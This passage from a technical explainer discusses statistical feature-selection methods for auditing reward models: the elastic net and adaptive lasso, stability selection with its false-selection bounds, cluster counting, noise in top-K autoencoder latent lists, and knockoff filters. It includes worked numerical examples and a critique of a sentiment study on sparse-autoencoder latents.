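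The drawback of the elastic net is that it usually keeps more features than the lasso. In one of Zou and Hastie's simulations, there were 25 irrelevant features and 15 relevant ones, which formed three highly correlated groups of five. The lasso kept a median of 11 features and the elastic net 16. In another simulation, with three relevant features out of eight, the lasso kept five and the elastic net six.

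The elastic net still selects length alongside examples and reasons. Its squared penalty shrinks the coefficients of the two true features further, which leaves more for length to explain. Length's covariance with the residual is still 1.2 times that of each true feature.

Zou's adaptive lasso does deal with this case. It first estimates every coefficient, for example with an unpenalised fit, and then penalises each feature in inverse proportion to the size of its estimate. If the first fit gives 0.97 for examples, 1.04 for reasons and 0.05 for length, the penalty on length is 20 times the basic penalty $\beta$. Length's covariance with the remainder is still only about 1.2 times $\beta$, so length stays out. Zou proves that, with a suitable penalty, the method selects the right set with probability approaching 1, and extends the result to a class of models that includes logistic regression.

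With near-duplicates, however, the first estimate is unreliable. If headings win 22 of the 40 odd pairs, an unpenalised fit gives headings a coefficient of 0.52 and lists one of 0.32. The adaptive lasso then penalises lists 1.6 times as heavily as headings. If headings win 18, it penalises headings more heavily by the same ratio. A difference of four labels now affects the penalty as well as the fit, so the model is more likely to keep only one of the two features.

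Another approach is to remove the correlations before fitting. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) puts the features in order and shows that the irrepresentable condition can hold if each relevant feature comes before the irrelevant features correlated with it. If length came last, the analyst would subtract the part of length that examples and reasons predict, and the rest would have no effect. If length came first, it would get credit for part of both true effects, and the meaning of "examples" would change to "more examples than the length would suggest".

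The simplest remedy for near-duplicates is to group them. An analyst could replace headings and lists with their average and call it "visible structure". In the 40 odd pairs the average doesn't differ between the answers, so those labels no longer affect the selection. The new feature can enter once $\beta$ falls below 0.192, whatever $k$ is. Grouping can also make the remaining problem smaller because, as *A Component Lasso* (2013) explains, if features fall into blocks that are uncorrelated with each other, the irrepresentable condition has to hold only within each block.

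Grouping should use the features' correlations and not the preference labels, because groups that depend on the labels could change when a few labels do. The analyst also has to decide how correlated features must be to merge them. A threshold of 0.9 would merge headings and lists but leave length separate from examples and reasons. A threshold of 0.5 could combine length, examples and reasons into one feature that is hard to interpret.

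After grouping, an auditor can report that annotators reward visible structure, but not whether they care about headings or lists. To find out, the developer would need more pairs in which one response uses headings and the other uses lists. With 400 such pairs instead of 40, the margin of error on the share in which annotators prefer headings would fall from about 15 percentage points to about five.

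## Resampling the comparisons and counting how often a feature is selected

A developer who can't pay for more comparisons can still estimate how much the list would change with a new sample, usually by refitting the model on many random halves of the existing data. A feature's selection frequency is the share of these fits that select it.

### Drawing half-samples and refitting

For each half-sample, the analyst should draw whole prompts at random and keep all of a prompt's pairs together. If each prompt has four answers and annotators compare all six pairs, drawing half of the pairs instead would still include at least one pair from about 98% of the prompts, so an unusual prompt would affect nearly every fit. The half-samples would then be more alike than samples of new prompts. For example, if a feature's chosen-minus-rejected difference has a correlation of 0.2 between pairs with the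 same prompt, its average varies only 71% as much across half-samples of pairs as across half-samples of prompts. Pairs that share an annotator are also related, and drawing whole prompts doesn't account for that.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Split the prompts at random into two halves.
2. Fit the model to each half separately, at every penalty strength on a fixed grid. Repeat every step that uses the labels, such as ranking latents.
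3. Record which features each fit selects, and with which sign.
4. Do this for 50 random splits, which gives 100 fits.
5. For each feature, plot the selection frequency against the penalty strength.

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced the method and calls these curves stability paths. The method keeps the features whose curve reaches a threshold $\pi$ somewhere on the grid. The original version draws one half of the data each time. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, use both halves of each split, which they call complementary pairs. Stability selection doesn't require an L1 penalty. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), for example, combines it with boosting, which builds a model in small steps.

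A hundred fits on half the data take as much compute as 50 full fits, or about 5.5 times as much as tenfold cross-validation. That is trivial for an L1 fit on 32 features, but the same procedure would require training a model like SARM 100 times.

The earlier example with headings and bullet lists had 1,000 pairs, of which 40 separated the two features. If those 40 split evenly, the frequencies are roughly:

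| $\beta$ | Headings | Bullet lists | At least one of them | An unrelated, irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 2% |

A single fit at $\beta=0.15$ might have listed only headings. The 70% warns the reader that many other fits would have left headings out.

The frequencies depend on the dataset. If headings win 22 of the 40 odd pairs instead of 20, the frequencies at $\beta=0.15$ are about 87% for headings and 47% for lists. If headings win 18, the two frequencies swap. Drawing more half-samples reduces only the error from the random splits, not the uncertainty that comes from the dataset. The error from the splits is about three percentage points for a frequency of 90% based on 100 half-samples.

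Features are also harder to select from half the data than from all of it. Shah and Samworth note that the selection frequency is an unbiased estimate of the chance of selection with half the data, but generally not with the full dataset. Suppose the penalty is two standard errors at any sample size, and a feature's effect is three standard errors in the full data. A fit on all the data then has an 84% chance of selecting the feature, and a fit on half the data has a 55% chance. A low frequency may therefore only mean that the effect is weak or the feature is rare. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which describes a software framework for scientific data, likewise warns that an excluded feature can still be informative.

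Bootstrapping, which draws with replacement, can give biased estimates of how often the original fit selects a feature. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found this bias in a simulation with a single cross-validated penalty. The paper leaves open whether the bias conflicts with the theory of stability selection.

### How many false selections to expect

The main attraction of stability selection is a limit on the number of irrelevant features that pass. Let $p$ be the number of features, $q$ the average number that a fit on half the data selects at any penalty on the grid, and $V$ the number of irrelevant features that pass the threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

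$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}\qquad\text{for }\pi>\tfrac12 .$$

The argument is easiest to follow with complementary pairs, where each split gives two fits, one on each half of the data. If a feature has a frequency of 0.9 over 50 splits, 10 of the 100 fits omit it. Those omissions affect at most 10 splits, so both fits select the feature in at least 40 of the 50. Because the two halves share no data, if one fit selects an irrelevant feature with probability $s$, both select it with probability $s^2$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this happens in at least 80% of the splits is at most $s^2/0.8$. If $s$ is at most $q/p$, the average share of features that a fit selects, summing over the $p$ features gives the bound.

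Two assumptions ensure that $s$ is at most $q/p$. The fit must do no worse than random guessing, which is a mild requirement. The irrelevant features must also be "exchangeable", which implies that each is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that this second assumption is stronger than one would wish.

With $\pi=0.9$, a dictionary of 32 features and eight selected per fit, the bound is $64/(0.8\times32)=2.5$. At most eight or nine features can pass, so more than a quarter of the list could be false without violating the guarantee. Requiring a feature to be selected in every fit lowers the bound only to 2. At a threshold of 0.9, the bound falls below 1 only if each fit selects at most five features. With 512 features and 20 selected per fit, the bound at the same threshold is 0.98. A small dictionary like WIMHF's is easy to read, but its guarantee is weaker because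 chance selections are spread over fewer features.

Shah and Samworth tighten the bound by assuming that, for rarely selected features, the share of splits in which both halves select the feature has a distribution with a single peak. With 50 splits and $\pi=0.9$, the bound falls from $1.25\,q^2/p$ to $0.43\,q^2/p$. A stricter assumption about the distribution's shape, called $r$-concavity, gives a bound with no simple formula, but they publish tables of its values.

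Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, go further. Instead of taking the highest point of each feature's curve, they average a score over the penalties. The score is $(2\hat\pi-1)^2$ when the frequency $\hat\pi$ is at least one half, and zero otherwise. At a single penalty with $B$ splits, requiring a score of at least $\tau$ gives

$$E(V)\le\frac1\tau\left(\frac{q^2}{Bp}+\frac{(B-1)\,q^4}{B\,p^3}\right).$$

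A frequency of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 0.64. For a threshold of 0.9 and 50 splits, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound on false selections | 32 features, 8 per fit | 512 features, 20 per fit |
|---|---|---|
| Meinshausen and Bühlmann | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| Shah and Samworth, single peak | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Shah and Samworth, $r$-concave | Outside their tables | 0.05 |
| Melikechi and Miller, one penalty | 0.25 | 0.03 |

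Tighter bounds also let the analyst accept more features. With 512 features, the $r$-concave tables allow a threshold of 0.58 while keeping the bound below 1.

Shah and Samworth used gene activity to tell colon tumours from normal tissue, with a target of at most half a false selection. The original bound selected 1.1 genes on average and the $r$-concave bound selected 5.1, which reduced the classification error from about 22% to 16%. On the same kind of data with the same target, Melikechi and Miller selected 11 or 16 genes, depending on the score, compared with one under the original bound. Nobody knows which genes matter in these data, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. Their simulations are more informative because the relevant features are known. With 15 relevant features out of 200 and a target of one false selection, the older versions found two or three relevant features and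 the new ones found six and eight. Only the version that found eight also made a false selection.

The assumption behind the new bound is harder to justify than the assumption of a single peak. It requires the probability that all four halves of two different splits select a given irrelevant feature to be at most $(q/p)^4$, as if the splits used separate data. But the splits reuse the same pairs, so an accidental pattern in the dataset tends to recur. The assumption can still hold, because fits usually select irrelevant features less often than the average feature.

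Researchers also disagree about how much the settings matter. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that results vary little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, but Melikechi and Miller cite several later studies in which results vary a good deal. An auditor should therefore publish how often each feature was selected as well as the list of selected features.

The original procedure remains common in applied work. According to *RobustModelMaker*, this is because the procedure works with any algorithm, whereas the refined error control doesn't always carry over to models that aren't linear. The small network in SparseRM isn't linear. Another extension, *Causal Stability Selection* (2026), handles outcomes that the analyst has to estimate, and might help find which kinds of prompt make annotators more favourable to lists.

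### Irrelevant features with high frequencies

Correlated features can break the exchangeability assumption. In the earlier example, annotators rewarded examples and reasons but ignored length, and the L1 fit selected length at every penalty. With enough pairs, the fit to every half-sample would also select length, giving it a selection frequency of 100%, which passes any threshold.

Shah and Samworth avoid the assumption by instead bounding the number of selected features whose true chance of selection is low, usually below $q/p$. Their basic result holds for any data and any selection method, but it doesn't cover length, which has a high chance of selection. The bound concerns only how repeatably features are selected, so it can't show that a selected feature is relevant.

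The original bound can fail in simulations. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) set it to one false selection and found an average of 0.20 with the lasso, 1.27 with the group lasso, which selects whole groups of features, and 4.95 with a method that uses a more complex structure. The average also depended on the type of data. It was 12.95 for one type and less than 0.01 for three others.

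Meinshausen and Bühlmann offer a remedy for cases like length, the randomised lasso. Each fit multiplies the penalty on some randomly chosen features by a constant. Suppose each of the three features has an even chance of a doubled penalty. Length enters if

$$0.6\,(\beta_{\text{examples}}+\beta_{\text{reasons}})>\beta_{\text{length}} .$$

Length always enters the model when it has the ordinary penalty. When its penalty is doubled, it enters only if the other two penalties are doubled too, which happens a quarter of the time. Its selection frequency therefore falls from 100% to 62.5%, while examples and reasons stay at 100% as long as the basic penalty is small, say 0.1. A threshold of 90% gives the right list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can recover the relevant features even when Zhao and Yu's condition fails, under a different condition that limits how closely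 the features can duplicate one another.

"Stability Selection" also reports a test on 4,088 genes from 115 samples of bacteria, in which all but six of the genes were shuffled across the samples to make them irrelevant. The model chosen by cross-validation contained 14 shuffled genes. With ordinary stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. With the randomised lasso, all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled gene.

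### Counting near-duplicates together

Stability selection can also drop a feature that matters. At $\beta=0.15$, headings and lists each appear in 70% of fits, so both miss a threshold of 90%, although nearly every fit selects at least one of them. A reader of the final list would conclude that annotators don't care about visible structure.

In this example a weaker penalty solves the problem, because both features pass at 0.05. It doesn't help when the features are closer duplicates. If only four pairs separated headings from lists, each feature would be selected in about two thirds of the resamples even at 0.05.

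*Cluster Stability Selection* proves that ranking features by selection frequency can put a weaker influence above a stronger one. In its setting, the analyst observes the stronger influence only through two almost identical features but observes the weaker one directly. As the data grow, the first two features to enter the lasso are the weaker feature and one of the near-duplicates. Each near-duplicate's selection frequency tends to one half, and the weaker feature's tends to 1. In a simulation with ten near-duplicates, many features with weak effects were selected more often than the near-duplicates, and predictions were worse for most model sizes.

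The remedy is to form clusters of similar features before looking at the labels, and count a cluster as present whenever a fit selects at least one member:

$$\hat\Theta(C)=\frac{\text{number of fits that select at least one feature in }C}{\text{number of fits}} .$$

Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already suggested counting sets of related features this way. For headings and lists, the cluster's frequency is 100%. The earlier remedy averaged the two features before the fit, but here the model still contains both, so the auditor can also see how often each was chosen. *Cluster Stability Selection* suggests predicting with an average of the cluster's members, for example one weighted in proportion to their frequencies. Headings, with a frequency of 87%, would then get a weight of 0.65, and lists, with 47%, would get 0.35.

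The error bounds also apply when clusters replace features. On one dataset, WIMHF's 32 latents represented 24 distinct features. If the latents formed 24 clusters and each fit selected six of them, the original bound would be $36/(0.8\times24)$, or about 1.9.

Large clusters are more likely to be selected by chance, however. If a cluster has ten irrelevant members and a fit selects each with an independent chance of 10%, it selects at least one 65% of the time. The auditor should therefore report the cluster's size along with its frequency. Counting positive and negative coefficients separately also helps. Otherwise a cluster could reach 100% because half the fits reward headings and the other half penalise lists, which would be a serious disagreement about what annotators like.

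### A single score for the whole list

An auditor comparing two methods may want one number for the stability of each. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed an index based on the selection frequencies. With $d$ features, frequencies $\hat\pi_j$, and an average of $\bar k$ features selected per fit, the index for a large number of fits is

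$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\hat\pi_j(1-\hat\pi_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)} .$$

The numerator measures how much the selections vary from fit to fit, and the denominator is the variation expected if each fit chose its features at random. The index is 1 when every fit selects the same features and near 0 when the fits select at random.

Suppose every fit selects the same six of 32 features, half of the fits select each of another four, and no fit selects the remaining 22. The fits select $6+4\times0.5=8$ features on average. Each of the four uncertain features contributes $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ to the sum, so the numerator is $1/32=0.031$. The denominator is $0.25\times0.75=0.188$, and the index is $1-0.031/0.188=0.83$.

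The average Jaccard index for the same fits is about 0.78 if they select the four uncertain features independently. The two measures differ more when each list contains a large share of the features. If every fit selected 24 of the 32 features at random, two lists would share 18 features on average and contain about 30 between them, so the Jaccard index would be around 0.6, while the index of Nogueira and colleagues would be close to 0. For 256 latents out of more than 100,000, chance overlap is negligible, so correcting for it hardly matters.

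Neither number shows which features are unstable. The index also depends only on the frequencies, so it treats near-duplicates as unrelated. In the example, the four uncertain features could be two pairs of near-duplicates, with every fit selecting exactly one from each pair. Every list would then have the same content, but the index would still be 0.83. Counting selections by cluster instead of by feature raises it to 1. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses how to measure stability when features are correlated.

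The index comes with confidence intervals and tests, which the University of Manchester says can show whether one algorithm is significantly more reliable than another. But if the fits come from half-samples of one dataset, the interval reflects only the randomness of the splits. An auditor could make it as narrow as they liked by running more fits, without learning anything more about how the list of selected features would change with new prompts.

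### Noise in top-K lists

Stability selection works equally well for designs that rank features and keep the top $K$. SparseRM (Liu et al.) ranks latents by the gap between how often they fire on preferred and on rejected answers, and keeps 128 from each end of the ranking. An auditor can repeat the ranking on half-samples of the comparisons and count how often each latent is selected.

A calculation shows why this is worth doing. If a latent fires on 5% of answers whether or not annotators prefer them, and there are 1,000 independent answers on each side, the standard error of the gap is

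$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.05\times0.95}{1000}}\approx0.0097,$$

or about one percentage point. Now suppose a dictionary has 131,000 such latents, none of which has anything to do with preferences. The ranking still returns a list of 128 preferred latents. The 128 largest gaps lie more than 3.1 standard errors above zero, so every latent on the list has a gap of at least three points. A real effect would have to be larger than that to stand out.

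Three points is pessimistic for a real dictionary, because most latents fire on far fewer than 5% of answers. If only 2,000 latents were that common and the others were too rare to compete, the cut-off would be about 1.5 points.

Features selected by chance usually drop out when the selection is repeated on half-samples. In the case with 131,000 irrelevant latents, the gaps in a half-sample are noisier and the cut-off rises to about 4.3 points. A latent with a gap of 3.5 points in the full data is on the original list but is selected in only about 21% of half-samples. It would need a gap of about 5.5 points to be selected in 90% of them, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

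The original bound is also low here, at 0.63 irrelevant latents when 256 are selected out of 131,000 and the threshold is 0.9. But it assumes that the latents are exchangeable, and they aren't, because the gaps of common latents are noisier. Suppose the cut-off in half-samples is 1.5 points. An irrelevant latent that fires on 20% of answers then has about a 3.4% chance of being selected at the same end of the ranking in at least 90% of half-samples. If there were 100 such latents, about three would pass, roughly five times as many as the bound allows.

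Dividing each gap by its standard error before ranking would make the latents more comparable, although the auditor would need to require a minimum number of activations to handle very rare ones. The auditor can also test the procedure by swapping the chosen and rejected labels at random, with all the pairs for a prompt swapped together or not at all. This removes any real relation to preferences but keeps the correlations between latents. If several latents still pass, the threshold is too low.

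### Published checks

A search of arXiv for papers since 2025 found none that used stability selection on a reward model. The closest was *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder to separate stable from unstable features. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair if rewording the answers reverses the model's preference, although the meaning and the human preference stay the same. This is a property of one trained model, so a feature could be stable in this sense and still no longer be selected when the auditor draws other prompts.

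In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a small test of a top-$K$ list, made to find latents that help a small Gemma model with mathematics rather than to choose features for a reward model. They kept latents that fire on most problems, amplified each one and ranked them by how much the model's answers improved. They repeated this on three sets of problems and listed the top five latents for each. The same latent came first every time, and three of the five were on all three lists, which they call a remarkable degree of consistency.

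The Jaccard index for the three pairs of lists is 0.43, 0.67 and 0.43. In two of the pairs, the lists differ in two of their five latents, even though the model and the dictionary stayed the same. This is a reason to rely on the top latent more than on the full list. Since there were only three runs, even a latent on all three lists might have a selection frequency well below 90%. A latent with a true frequency of 70%, for example, would appear on all three lists 34% of the time.

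## Limiting false selections with knockoff features

An L1 fit can often select a feature that annotators don't care about. In the earlier example, it would select length in every half-sample, although annotators cared only about examples and reasons. An auditor can detect such a feature by adding a knockoff, an artificial copy with the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the labels. If length's knockoff gets about as large a coefficient as length, then length's coefficient isn't evidence that annotators value length.

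### What counts as a false selection

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature null if it adds nothing about the label once all the other features are known:

$$Y\ \perp\ X_j\ \big|\ X_{-j},$$

where $Y$ is the label, $X_j$ the feature and $X_{-j}$ all the others. Length is null in the example. Among pairs with the same differences in examples and reasons, knowing which answer is longer doesn't help to predict the choice. If a logistic regression describes the labels correctly, the null features are those with a true coefficient of zero, provided that no feature is perfectly predictable from the others.

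Whether a feature is null depends on what else the analyst measured. If the analyst left out the feature for reasons, length would carry information about them and would no longer be null. Exact duplicates also make each other null. If headings and bullet lists always occurred together, neither would add information beyond the other, so a correct selection would omit both even if annotators strongly preferred visible structure.

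A false selection is a selected feature that is null. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of selected features that are null, where the share is zero if no features are selected.

### From copies to a list

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, introduced the method for linear models with more observations than features. The later version by Candès and colleagues, Model-X knockoffs, makes no assumption about how the labels depend on the features, but it requires the distribution of the features. It has four steps:

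1. Build a copy of every feature without using the labels.
2. Fit one L1 model to the originals and the copies together.
3. Score each feature as $W_j=|w_j|-|\tilde w_j|$, its own absolute coefficient minus its copy's.
4. Select the features whose scores reach a threshold $\tau$.

If the features are Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation matrix $\Sigma$, the analyst can draw the copies $\tilde x$ of a row $x$ as

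$$\tilde x=(I-S\Sigma^{-1})\,x+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise covariance}=2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S,$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_j$. Each copy then has the same correlations with the other features as its original, and a correlation of $1-s_j$ with the original itself. A larger $s_j$ makes a real effect easier to detect, because the copy resembles the original less. The correlations between features limit how large it can be. With examples, reasons and length, the largest value that all three can share is 0.30, so each copy has a correlation of 0.70 with its original.

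For any given size, a null feature's score is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose the columns for length and its copy were swapped before the fit. The fit treats all columns alike, so the two coefficients would also swap, and the score for length would change sign but keep its size. Because length is null, the swapped data are exactly as probable as the original data. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the scores, the signs of the null ones are independent and each is positive with probability one half. Relevant features tend to have positive scores because their copies lack the direct connection to the label.

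The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many null features have large positive ones. The knockoff+ threshold uses this count. The candidates for the threshold are the sizes of the non-zero scores. For a candidate $t$, let $n_+(t)$ be the number of scores of at least $t$, and $n_-(t)$ the number of scores of at most $-t$. With a target FDR of $q$, the threshold $\tau$ is the smallest candidate that satisfies

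$$\frac{1+n_-(t)}{n_+(t)}\le q .$$

Suppose the largest scores in size are 0.90, 0.71, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.33, −0.21, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12, and all others are close to zero. Some of the candidate thresholds give:

| $t$ | Scores of at least $t$ | Scores of at most $-t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.21 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.12 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |

At a target of 20%, the threshold is 0.33 and the list has six features. At 10%, no threshold qualifies, so the list is empty.

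To see why the rule limits the FDR, let $V^+$ be the number of null features with scores of at least $\tau$, and $V^-$ the number with scores of at most $-\tau$. If the list has $k$ features, the share of false selections is

$$\frac{V^+}{k}=\frac{V^+}{1+V^-}\cdot\frac{1+V^-}{k}\ \le\ \frac{V^+}{1+V^-}\cdot q .$$

For a threshold fixed in advance with $N$ null scores beyond it in either direction, $V^+$ has the same distribution as the number of heads in $N$ fair coin tosses, and the average of $V^+/(1+V^-)$ is $1-2^{-N}$. This is below 1, so the FDR is below $q$. Barber and Candès prove that this bound on the FDR also holds when the data determine the threshold. Without the added 1 in the numerator, the average could exceed 1 and the guarantee would fail.

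### Nothing, or at least ten features

The same added 1 creates a problem for small dictionaries. With no negative scores beyond the threshold, a list of $k$ features has a ratio of $1/k$, so a target of 10% requires at least ten features. With one such score the list needs at least 20 features, and with two it needs at least 30. WIMHF has 32 latents, so a list at this target is either empty or includes at least ten of them, nearly a third of the dictionary.

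Suppose annotators respond to eight of the 32 latents, and these have the eight largest scores. The other 24 are null, with smaller, non-zero scores. The list can reach ten latents only if the next two scores are both positive, which happens 25% of the time. Otherwise it is almost certain to be empty. Whenever the method selects anything, at least two of the selections are false. The FDR is still about 6.6%, because three quarters of the lists are empty and count as having no false selections.

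If the analyst sets a target of 20% before looking at the scores, the minimum falls to five features, and all eight relevant latents would pass. The analyst could also drop the added 1, as Barber and Candès do in a variant called the knockoff filter. This variant limits a modified FDR, which adds $1/q$ to the number of selected features in the denominator. At a target of 10%, lists of eight features could then contain 1.8 false ones on average.

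For a model with so few features, the conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues may be a better choice. It redraws one feature many times from its distribution given the others, refits the model each time, and counts how often the redrawn feature scores at least as high as the real one. This gives a p-value for each feature. With 32 latents and 1,000 redraws each, the test requires 32,000 small regressions, which is feasible. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to select features from their p-values, has no minimum of ten, although it doesn't strictly guarantee FDR control when the p-values depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

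### An application to autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find latents related to sentiment. The study ran a published autoencoder with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, each labelled positive or negative. It kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, built a Gaussian copy of each, and fitted an L1 logistic regression to all 1,024 columns. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not.

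Under the threshold rule, at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or less, since $12/129$ is 9.3% and $13/129$ would exceed 10%. If the copies are valid, a similar number of the 129 are probably false. But the signs of null latents are random, so with 11 on the negative side there could easily be seven to 17 on the positive side, and 17 would be 13% of the list. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The FDR guarantee doesn't support that claim, because it limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions of the study, not the share on any one list.

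The claim that 75% of the latents are irrelevant conflicts with the study's scores. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. If null scores are positive as often as negative, only about 180 of the positive scores can belong to null latents, which leaves roughly 150 relevant latents, or 30%. The true share could be much higher because the study gave every copy the same $s$. Candès and colleagues warn that with many features, this makes copies nearly indistinguishable from their originals, so the method misses many real effects.

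As evidence of quality, Enkhbayar reports that the average score of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest. But Enkhbayar selected these latents for their high scores, so some separation is inevitable. If all 512 scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the ratio for the top quarter would still be about 2.0. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by a typical standard deviation, was 1.79. Enkhbayar calls this large and meaningful, but the same random draws would give about 2.7.

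The five most negative scores ranged from −0.445 to −0.297. Enkhbayar interprets them as signs of latents that are actively misleading about sentiment. But null features should have negative scores half the time, and the threshold relies on this. With hundreds of null latents, one would expect a few large negative scores.

The study's other evidence is limited. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it, so it doesn't show how well the latents predict sentiment in other sentences. All the results come from one seed, and another seed would produce different knockoff copies and probably a somewhat different list of selected latents. The study describes itself as the first use of Model-X knockoffs in interpretability, but *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper that used knockoffs to explain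 image classifiers through concepts.

### Copies with the wrong distribution

Gaussian copies imitate latent activations poorly. The latent with the third-highest score in the study was active on 5.2% of sentences and exactly zero on the others. Its copy contains random noise in every row, so it is almost never zero and is often negative. The two columns are therefore easy to tell apart, but the coin-flip argument requires a null feature to be indistinguishable from its copy.

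Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, bound how much such errors can raise the FDR. For each null feature, they take the ratio of the probability of the observed columns to their probability after swapping the feature and its copy. For any $\epsilon \geq 0$, the FDR is at most $q\,e^{\epsilon}$ plus the probability that the logarithm of this ratio exceeds $\epsilon$ for some null feature. The logarithm is a sum over all rows, so small errors in each row can add up to a large one.

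With 32 features and 10,000 rows, the bound for a 10% target is about 18% if the log ratio for a single row never exceeds 0.001. If the limit per row is 0.01, the bound is far above 100% and therefore useless. More labelled data loosen the bound unless the analyst also estimates the features' distribution more accurately.

Even these calculations don't apply directly to sparse latents. The theorem assumes that the true and assumed distributions allow the same values and that the analyst didn't estimate the assumed distribution from the data being tested, but the sentiment study meets neither condition.

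The actual FDR may still be close to the target, because the bound covers every way of scoring features, including ones designed to tell originals from copies, and L1 coefficients use much less of the information in each column. *ARK* (2023) cites many experiments in which knockoffs controlled the FDR with an estimated or wrong feature distribution. But Barber and colleagues point to exceptions where copies that matched only the means and covariances of heavy-tailed features failed to control it. Latents that are usually zero and occasionally large resemble those heavy-tailed features more than Gaussian ones.

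An auditor can test this by simulation. They keep the actual features, choose a few to be relevant, generate artificial labels from those few, and run the whole procedure. Because they know which features are null, they can calculate the share of selections that are false and average it over many repetitions. If the average is well above the target, they need better copies. Neural networks can learn to generate copies for features of any distribution. However, Shen, Yan and Zhao, who developed one such method called DeepDRK, found that existing methods often fail to make originals and copies interchangeable on actual samples, which makes real effects harder to find.

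### Knockoffs for preference pairs

To use the method on a reward model, the analyst makes each pair of answers a row, and each column holds the difference between the two answers' values for one feature. If the analyst always subtracts the rejected answer's values from the chosen answer's, the columns already contain the label. In the invented example with 100 pairs, the average difference for lists was 0.54 in favour of the chosen answer. A copy built to match that average would also favour the chosen answer, so it would look relevant too.

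To fix this, the analyst can randomly call one answer A and the other B, subtract B's features from A's, and use whether A won as the label. The average difference is then zero whatever annotators prefer, and the copies can't reveal which answer won. If the annotation site already randomised which answer appeared on the left, the analyst can use that order and add an intercept to the model to measure any tendency to pick one side.

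The knockoff copies depend only on the features, so the analyst can estimate the features' distribution from pairs without labels. This is an advantage for preference data, because a developer can generate as many unlabelled pairs as needed by having a chatbot answer each prompt twice. The prompts and the chatbot should match those in the labelled data, because otherwise the copies would imitate the wrong distribution.

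The method also assumes that the rows are independent, but pairs from the same prompt are correlated. In the earlier example, with six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the standard deviation of a null feature's average would be about 1.4 times that of its copy's, because the copy's noise is drawn separately for each pair. The null feature would then score higher than its copy about 61% of the time instead of 50%, and even more often among large scores. The simplest solution is to use one pair per prompt.

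### Removing the randomness of the copies

Each draw of the copies gives different scores, so two analysts with the same data can select different features. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020), in *Derandomizing Knockoffs*, draw the copies many times, run the selection with each draw, and keep the features selected in at least half of the runs. Each run uses a simpler rule than knockoff+. It goes through the scores from largest to smallest in absolute value, selects the positive ones, and stops at the $v$-th negative one.

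This limits the expected number of false selections instead of the FDR. That number is at most $v$ in a single run and at most $2v$ in the combined list. If the probability that a null feature is selected in exactly $k$ runs never increases with $k$, 31 runs are enough to reduce the combined list's limit to $v$.

The rule has no minimum of ten, so it suits small dictionaries much better. In the example with eight relevant latents out of 32, $v=1$ would keep all eight in every run, along with about one null latent on average. Ren and colleagues also found that combining runs detected considerably more relevant features than a single run.

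The method counts selections as stability selection does, but the frequencies mean something different because every run uses all the pairs and only the knockoff copies change. A latent selected in 100% of the runs might still be missing from a list based on new comparisons. To check for that as well, an auditor would have to repeat the whole procedure on half-samples.

Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, recovered a guarantee for the FDR by weighting the selections. In each run, a selected feature gets a weight of $p/(1+m)$, where $p$ is the number of features and $m$ is the number of scores at or below the negative threshold. Other features get zero. The analyst averages the weights over the runs and takes the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ features have an average of

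$$\frac{p}{q\,k}\quad\text{or more}.$$

In their experiments, the lists varied far less from run to run, and the method found about as many relevant features as ordinary knockoffs.

With a 10% target, however, the list must again contain at least ten latents, because no weight can exceed $p$ and $k$ must therefore be at least $1/q$. With 32 latents, a list of exactly ten would require all ten to be selected in every run, with no negative score beyond the threshold. A list of 16 would require each latent to have an average weight of at least 20, so each must be selected in at least 62.5% of the runs.

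### Knockoffs for groups of features

Near-duplicate features also cause problems for knockoffs. Headings and bullet lists had a correlation of 0.92 in the earlier example. The knockoff copy of headings must have the same correlation with lists, so it must also resemble headings. With these two features alone, the largest shared $s$ is 0.16, so each copy has a correlation of 0.84 with its original. The fit can then easily assign part of a real effect to a copy.

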